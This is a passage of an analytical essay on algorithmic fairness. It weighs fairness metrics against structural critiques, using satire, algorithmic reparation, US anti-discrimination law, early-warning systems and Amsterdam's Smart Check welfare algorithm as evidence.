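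*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) takes this argument to an extreme in a satire modelled on Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*. In it, an algorithm selects elderly people to be ground into nutritious slurry, and the company behind it wants to satisfy a popular ethical framework of fairness, accountability and transparency. An audit finds that the algorithm selects some groups more often than others, so the engineers adjust it, and tables of before-and-after rates show the improvement. The company also adds a ten-second window for appeals, to provide accountability, and measures for transparency. These changes make the system much more ethical by the framework's standards, but it still kills people for food.

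This is an effective proof that passing such tests isn't enough to make a system just. It is less convincing when the decision itself is worth making. A hospital with too few places in a care programme has to choose among patients, and it matters whether it chooses fairly.

Two of the satirists returned to the idea with new co-authors in *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), which satirises pluralistic alignment, the effort to make language models reflect the differing values of many communities. Its fictional company surveys 32 communities, adjusts its model until each group is sent to the slurry at the rate its neighbours prefer, and discards complaints as outliers. Outside the satire, Hong and colleagues say they object to treating values as a technical problem when doing so helps a harmful system operate, but do not consider all alignment work evil.

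### Algorithmic reparation

The most developed alternative to fairness metrics is algorithmic reparation. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) accuse fair machine learning of "algorithmic idealism". They argue that three of its familiar techniques fail to address systemic inequalities: removing race or gender from the data, equalising measures such as error rates, and calibrating scores. In their view, a society with entrenched discrimination needs algorithms that identify and undo harm, and people should sometimes decide not to use an algorithm or remove one already in use.

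Their main example, which Charley Johnson (2023) retells in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, is a recruitment tool that Amazon developed from 2014. Amazon hoped to avoid bias by removing markers of identity from applications. But the tool was trained on ten years of employment data from a male-dominated industry, and it lowered an applicant's score for any sign that she was a woman. A reparative version would make gender a primary variable. It could raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and perhaps lower scores that reflect stereotypes of white masculinity, with further adjustments for race, age and disability.

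This proposal combines two kinds of adjustment that need different justifications. Suppose a man and a woman are equally able, but the tool's bias gives him 70 points and her 60. Adding ten points to her score corrects the measurement, while adding twenty also compensates for something outside her application, such as decades in which the industry hired few women. Davis and colleagues want to rectify those social conditions as well as the score, but an engineer can't work out from a history of exclusion how many points to add. An employer would also need to compare hiring rates across groups to see whether the adjustment had worked, so reparation would still need something like a fairness metric.

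Other proposals would repair the conditions behind the scores. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) describes algorithms that could estimate the cost of housing reparations or help lending programmes redress past discrimination. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024) gives a mathematical reason to consider such policies. If policymakers can equalise base rates, they can satisfy several normally incompatible metrics at once.

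In the earlier invented example, groups with reoffending rates of 50% and 20% had false positive rates of 20% and 5%. If a jobs programme brought the higher reoffending rate down to 20%, a tool that caught the same share of reoffenders, and whose flags were right as often, would have a false positive rate of 5% in both groups. Policymakers would need to understand the long-term effects of their actions and have enough freedom to equalise the rates, and the paper acknowledges that they may lack both.

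In *The Injustice of Fairness*, published in June, Davis and Williams (2026) extended the case for reparation to a book. They argue that efforts to make algorithms fair have failed and will keep failing, and they propose basing algorithmic ethics on repair and redress in areas from health care and housing to dating. They treat algorithms as "entry points and levers" for social change, a more ambitious aim than correcting a hiring score. Khari Johnson (2022) reported in *A Move for 'Algorithmic Reparation' Calls for Racial Justice in AI* that supporters of reparation were already asking whether any given model shifts power. They also suggested learning from librarians, who have long had to consider how to collect information about people ethically.

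Some researchers apply the idea to making datasets. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) studies Tattle, an organisation that builds datasets and tools in response to harms, but deliberately avoids a yes-or-no answer to the question in its title.

### What US law allows

An American employer who adopted the reparative hiring tool would risk violating anti-discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat an applicant worse because of race or sex. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause applies to government bodies, and courts presume that these bodies may not classify individuals by race unless they have a compelling reason and use narrowly tailored means. Both rules apply even when the employer or agency has good intentions.

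Pauline Kim (*Race-Aware Algorithms*, 2022) argues that many defenders of race-conscious design concede too much by starting with affirmative action, where the burden of justification is heavy. She would first ask whether a given design step discriminates against anyone. Building a model involves many choices, and equally accurate models often disagree about the same person. No single model is correct, so a rejected white applicant cannot easily show that a fairer design took a place he would otherwise have had.

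A dispute over firefighters in New Haven illustrates the limits of this argument. The city threw out the results of a promotion exam because nearly everyone it would have promoted was white, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Kim reads the decision as protecting candidates who had already prepared for and taken that exam. On her reading, the city could still design a fairer exam for the future. She applies similar reasoning to algorithms, on which she found no direct case law:

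| Step in building a model | Kim's view of its legality |
|---|---|
| Adding data on an under-represented group, or dropping biased evaluations | Lawful |
| Changing what the model predicts to avoid an unfair disparity | Lawful |
| Automatically removing features linked to race until a disparity shrinks | Uncertain |
| Using race when the model scores individuals | Depends on how; sometimes defensible |
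| Selecting a fixed share of each racial group | Probably unlawful |

Kim's answer protects much ordinary fairness work but much less of the reparative proposal. Raising or lowering applicants' scores by group resembles race-norming, the practice of adjusting employment test scores by race, which Title VII specifically prohibits. Kim notes that a model which reads CVs might not count as an employment test. An employer could also cite *United Steelworkers v. Weber*, where the Supreme Court upheld a temporary plan that reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers. But the employer would then have to defend an affirmative action plan, a burden Kim hoped to avoid.

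Kim's article also predates the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard, which struck down the use of race in college admissions. Deborah Hellman, in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, finds that constitutional doctrine is now inconsistent on whether an institution may deliberately choose race-neutral criteria to achieve racial diversity. Public bodies may therefore have less legal room to act than Kim suggests.

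### Acting on a structural diagnosis

Even someone who accepts the structural argument may have to make a decision before anyone can change the structure. Charley Johnson recounts a case from the University of Southern California, where the communications scholar Mike Ananny sat on a task force that examined software for detecting cheating in remote exams. The software had a higher error rate for dark-skinned students. Ananny traced the fault to several possible sources: the data and models, the assumption that every student had a quiet room, teachers who accepted the flags without question, and a university that depended on large classes and little staff time. These explanations may all be right, but they lead to different actions. A student accused this week needs a teacher to question the flag, because smaller classes will come too late to help her.

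Hoffmann's recommendations are mainly directions for research, such as paying more attention to how systems produce advantage. Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* offers something closer to a procedure, a flowchart that begins with concern about inequality in a particular decision. The user considers whether disparities in the data reflect social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, ordinary fairness methods are appropriate. Otherwise, the user looks for reforms to the social conditions or to the decision itself.

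Chouldechova's calculation about penalties shows why changing the decision can help. She calculated an average gap of two and a half months between Black and white non-reoffenders by assuming that a flag adds a year to the penalty. If a flag adds a week, the gap falls to about a day and a half, even though the tool and its error rates stay the same. A court could make that change without waiting for base rates to converge, if the law gave it the discretion.

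Green's 2026 book, *Algorithmic Realism*, grew out of the question other data scientists most often asked about his criticisms, "How do I do that?" He proposes a method for choosing, building and evaluating algorithms according to their real-world effects. In an interview with Hendrix in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (2026), he traces the idea to an early project in Memphis, where his team built a model to predict which properties needed investment. The city struggled to maintain the software and lacked the money to repair or demolish the properties the model identified.

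## The case for measuring, and the evidence on each disagreement

### Does measuring expose injustice or give it cover?

Some researchers who work on fairness metrics accept much of the structural criticism and still think measurement can help. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) rejects the idea that software can solve injustice on its own and describes four more modest roles that computing research could play for people who want deeper reform.

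One role of fairness metrics is to find problems, and Abebe and colleagues think of them in this way. Buolamwini and Gebru's study found that several commercial facial analysis systems performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements to their products. Further research and campaigning followed, and some governments later restricted or banned facial recognition. The evidence of unequal accuracy helped people challenge the use of the technology as well as its error rates.

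Computing can also act as a "formalizer", because someone has to specify an algorithm's goal exactly. At a US bail hearing, the legally relevant risk is that the defendant will flee or violently harm someone. Many risk assessment tools instead predict any missed court date, including one missed for lack of transport. Once the prediction target is explicit, a defence lawyer can object to it.

Stating a goal exactly can also reveal a disagreement that vague wording hides. Suppose a city can subsidise one of two households. The money would cut the first household's chance of financial ruin from 90% to 85%, and the second's from 40% to 10%. Helping the second prevents more hardship in total, while helping the first does more for whoever is worst off. Either aim is a reasonable reading of "protect struggling families", and Abebe and colleagues cite research in which such goals sometimes ranked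 households in exactly opposite orders.

The third role is rebuttal, in which technical experts explain what a system cannot do. Computing scholars told US Immigration and Customs Enforcement that no algorithm could reliably judge whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". The agency later dropped the plan. The impossibility result is also a rebuttal, since it rules out a promise that any vendor might make. However, officials may take a rebuttal to mean "this doesn't work yet" and pay for a better version.

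Abebe and colleagues call the last role "synecdoche", after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is about software that administers public services, but her main concern is poverty. Abebe and colleagues think the book drew more attention than a general book about inequality might have. But readers may also blame the software and forget the welfare policy behind it.

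The same researchers warn that a diagnostic can become a target. Regulators meant the four-fifths rule only as a guide, but some practitioners now enforce it strictly and give too little attention to other kinds of discrimination.

Narayanan thinks something similar has happened with hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors check whether the products can predict job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, which analyses video interviews, found that digitally adding glasses or a bookshelf to the same video produced a much higher score. An audit for bias alone could miss this kind of failure, because even a tool that rejected 30% of applicants at random would satisfy both demographic parity and equal error rates.

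Narayanan's review of the past decade found few cases in which treating a problem as discrimination led to an adequate remedy. His examples are changes to Facebook's ad targeting, Amazon's decision to scrap its recruitment tool, and British police revisions to a tool that disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for such changes, and gives three reasons why harms persist elsewhere:

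- The disparity may be a symptom of a broken institution, which needs its own reform movement.
- People may have no way to get an explanation or appeal. These protections require staff, and organisations often automate to save on staff. In the Netherlands, false accusations of benefit fraud became a scandal that brought down the government in 2021.
- The remedy may be a political question. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks the public, rather than scholars, should decide how far a company must compensate for past segregation.

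This record is one former insider's assessment rather than a systematic count, and it can't show how many of the remedies would have happened without the metrics. The delivery case also supports both sides. Reporters exposed the gap in Amazon's delivery service by comparing where Black and white residents lived, but that comparison could not determine what obligations Amazon had.

### Can formal analysis take in structure?

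Green distinguishes between "formal" fairness, which means treating like cases alike in a single decision, and "substantive" fairness, which also takes into account the social conditions before the decision and its consequences. To show the limits of formal fairness, he imagines a risk assessment tool that never makes a mistake and so satisfies both equal error rates and predictive parity. But Black defendants reoffend at higher rates, which Green attributes to conditions created by discrimination, so a court that followed the tool would still jail a larger share of them.

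The reforms in Green's flowchart come from egalitarian philosophy and legal theory. The "relational" response is to reduce the differences between groups before anyone makes a decision. For example, access to education, welfare and affordable housing can all reduce crime. The "structural" response is to reduce the harm done to people who score badly. Several US jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Algorithms can still play a supporting part, as in states that use them to clear criminal records faster.

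Green says these reforms escape the impossibility result, but only the relational response can remove the mathematical conflict, by making base rates equal. The structural response leaves the conflict in place but lowers its stakes.

Green opposes building substantive equality into a mathematical model because he thinks this would narrow and distort it. Tang, London and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about measurement in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*. They want auditors to look beyond race and sex to "social determinants". A social determinant must describe a place or institution rather than an individual, it must vary largely because of social forces such as investment or policy, and any grouping behind it must not depend on the trait being measured. School funding in a postal district qualifies, but an applicant's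 race or postcode does not. Tang and colleagues point out that a government can improve the schools within a postcode but not the postcode itself, which is only a label.

Tang and colleagues first apply the idea to a mathematical model of college admissions. Applicants come from a rich region and a poor one, with minority applicants disproportionately from the poor one. Preparation depends on region, and within a region it does not vary by race. The college reserves places for minority applicants. They prove that this quota sets a higher bar for non-minority applicants from the poor region than for minority applicants from the rich region, unless the gap in preparation between the regions is large enough.

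Suppose 250 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority and the college has 120 places. If it reserves 45 for them, it admits 18% of minority applicants and 10% of the others, a ratio of 1.8. The college avoids the higher bar only if there is some score that applicants from the rich region are at least 1.8 times as likely to reach. If it reserves 60 places, the required ratio rises to 3. Larger quotas therefore make the problem more likely, and so does narrowing the gap between regions.

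The theorem compares the bars that two groups face. It shows that a policy designed around race alone can miss people who have the same disadvantages. It does not imply that poor applicants do better when regions are more unequal. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, it also leaves out discrimination within a region or school.

The researchers also examined census data for California. The median annual income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. An auditor who puts all these women in one group would miss this difference. Some gap is expected, though, because the index used to rank the areas itself measures socio-economic disadvantage.

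Their medical data, about 54,000 breast screening records from a US health system that applies one guideline everywhere, provide a better test. White women in poorer areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than white women in richer areas. The researchers then simulated 10,000 screenings in a poor area. When they replaced its usual screening ages with those of a rich area, early detections rose from 1,367 to 1,461, or about 7%. They do not claim to have shown what caused the delay, but a comparison by race and sex alone would have missed the delay itself.

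One objection is that an auditor could treat neighbourhood as another sensitive attribute. Tang and colleagues reply that their purpose is different because they want to identify conditions that someone could change. But one metric they propose, "social determinant parity", would compare outcomes across areas much as demographic parity compares them across races, so the main advance is in deciding what to compare.

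Acting on such findings is harder for an institution that bought its model from a vendor. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied early warning systems, which identify students who may not finish college so that advisers can contact them. Colleges often buy these systems under contracts that prevent them from inspecting or changing the model, so they can do little except adjust its predictions. The researchers used records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario to build a replica of the kind of model the college uses. Treating the replica as a model they could not inspect or change, they applied six published correction methods, some of which they had to adapt. They tested the results on 42,138 records they had set aside.

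One method flipped individual predictions to make the model equally good at recognising successful women and successful men:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Successful students correctly predicted to succeed, before | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| After | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Struggling students wrongly predicted to succeed, before | 56% | 41% |
| After | 84% | 73% |

The gap between women and men nearly vanished in the first measure and narrowed from about 15 percentage points to 10 in the second. But far more struggling students of both sexes would never have appeared on an adviser's list. McConvey and colleagues call this kind of result "fairness theatre". An auditor who looked only at differences between groups would have recorded an improvement on both measures.

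Two other methods treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one, so they adjusted predictions in favour of international students. The model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. In this setting, nobody contacts a student who receives a "favourable" prediction. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students whom the model missed rose from 56% to 77%.

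The remaining methods did little better. One would have flagged about half of all students, far more than advisers could contact, and two barely changed the original predictions. None worked well for students in the "unknown gender" category, a group of only 154 in which the college had combined non-binary students, people who declined to answer and missing records.

These results come from one college and a replica of a vendor's system, so a real one could behave differently. The assumption about group size came from the researchers' own implementations of the two methods. When they instead favoured the group with fewer predicted successes, one method roughly halved the gap between domestic and international students but missed more struggling domestic students. The other method changed no predictions. Neither rule could establish which students were disadvantaged, because that judgement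 requires knowledge of the college.

### Does improving a system delay deeper reform?

Critics also worry that a fairer tool makes a bad institution easier to keep. Green argues that risk assessment tools legitimise pretrial detention and hinder less punitive alternatives. Amsterdam's welfare algorithm, Smart Check, is a relevant case because the city tried hard to make it fair and let outsiders examine the results. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025). European data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains.

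The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, and officials hoped to conduct fewer of them and find real errors in a larger share. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and the model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

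The first version was still biased. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for it:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |
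| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 40% | 33% |

The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The third row, the false positive rate, shows a wider gap. In these data, a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so dividing by all applicants, as the second row does, makes the gap look smaller. Measured by the last row, the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

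To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for cases that had not merited investigation. The gap in wrongful flags between these two groups almost disappeared, but the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the table's last row grew. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened too.

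In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. An enforcement employee checked its decisions, according to the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation.

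Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The reversal in bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part in a pilot of this size.

Representatives of welfare recipients had opposed the project long before the pilot. Officials first presented it in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. The city dropped age and several other variables after the council objected, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the algorithm affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said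 the council had distrusted the project from the start. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients.

Better procedures might not win over benefit recipients. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that even a right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI and did not overcome their basic opposition to it.

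Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about one more year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent around €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

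Supporters of measurement can point out that the city's tests exposed Smart Check's failure before the system became permanent, and were the official's main reason for stopping it. The tests also showed that caseworkers were biased, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory, but now the city had figures.

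Critics can reply that the Participation Council had reached the same decision 20 months earlier without using a metric. Its argument about proportionality would have applied even if the model had treated every group equally. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, worried that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kinds of profiling the city considered justified. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

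After ending Smart Check, the city went back to its caseworkers and repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that stopping it was "a bit like no decision". Ending Smart Check should have helped if it had been the main obstacle to reform, so this is evidence against the delay argument. It is only weak evidence, because the city also says that national law obliges it to punish welfare recipients and limits what it can change.

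Evidence for the other side comes from Los Angeles, where the city used a system to rank homeless people for scarce housing. Eubanks criticised the system for treating a basic need as something to ration. But Abebe and colleagues note that a 2016 city strategy report drew on the system, and that funding for low-income housing and homelessness services later increased. This doesn't prove that the system caused the increase.

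Narayanan is sympathetic to the view that small improvements can forestall deeper reform, but he concedes it is "hard to test empirically". A good test would compare institutions that improved their algorithms with similar ones that did not, and follow them long enough to see which changed their policies. Amsterdam offers no such comparison, because nobody knows what the city would have done with the same money and staff if it had never started Smart Check.
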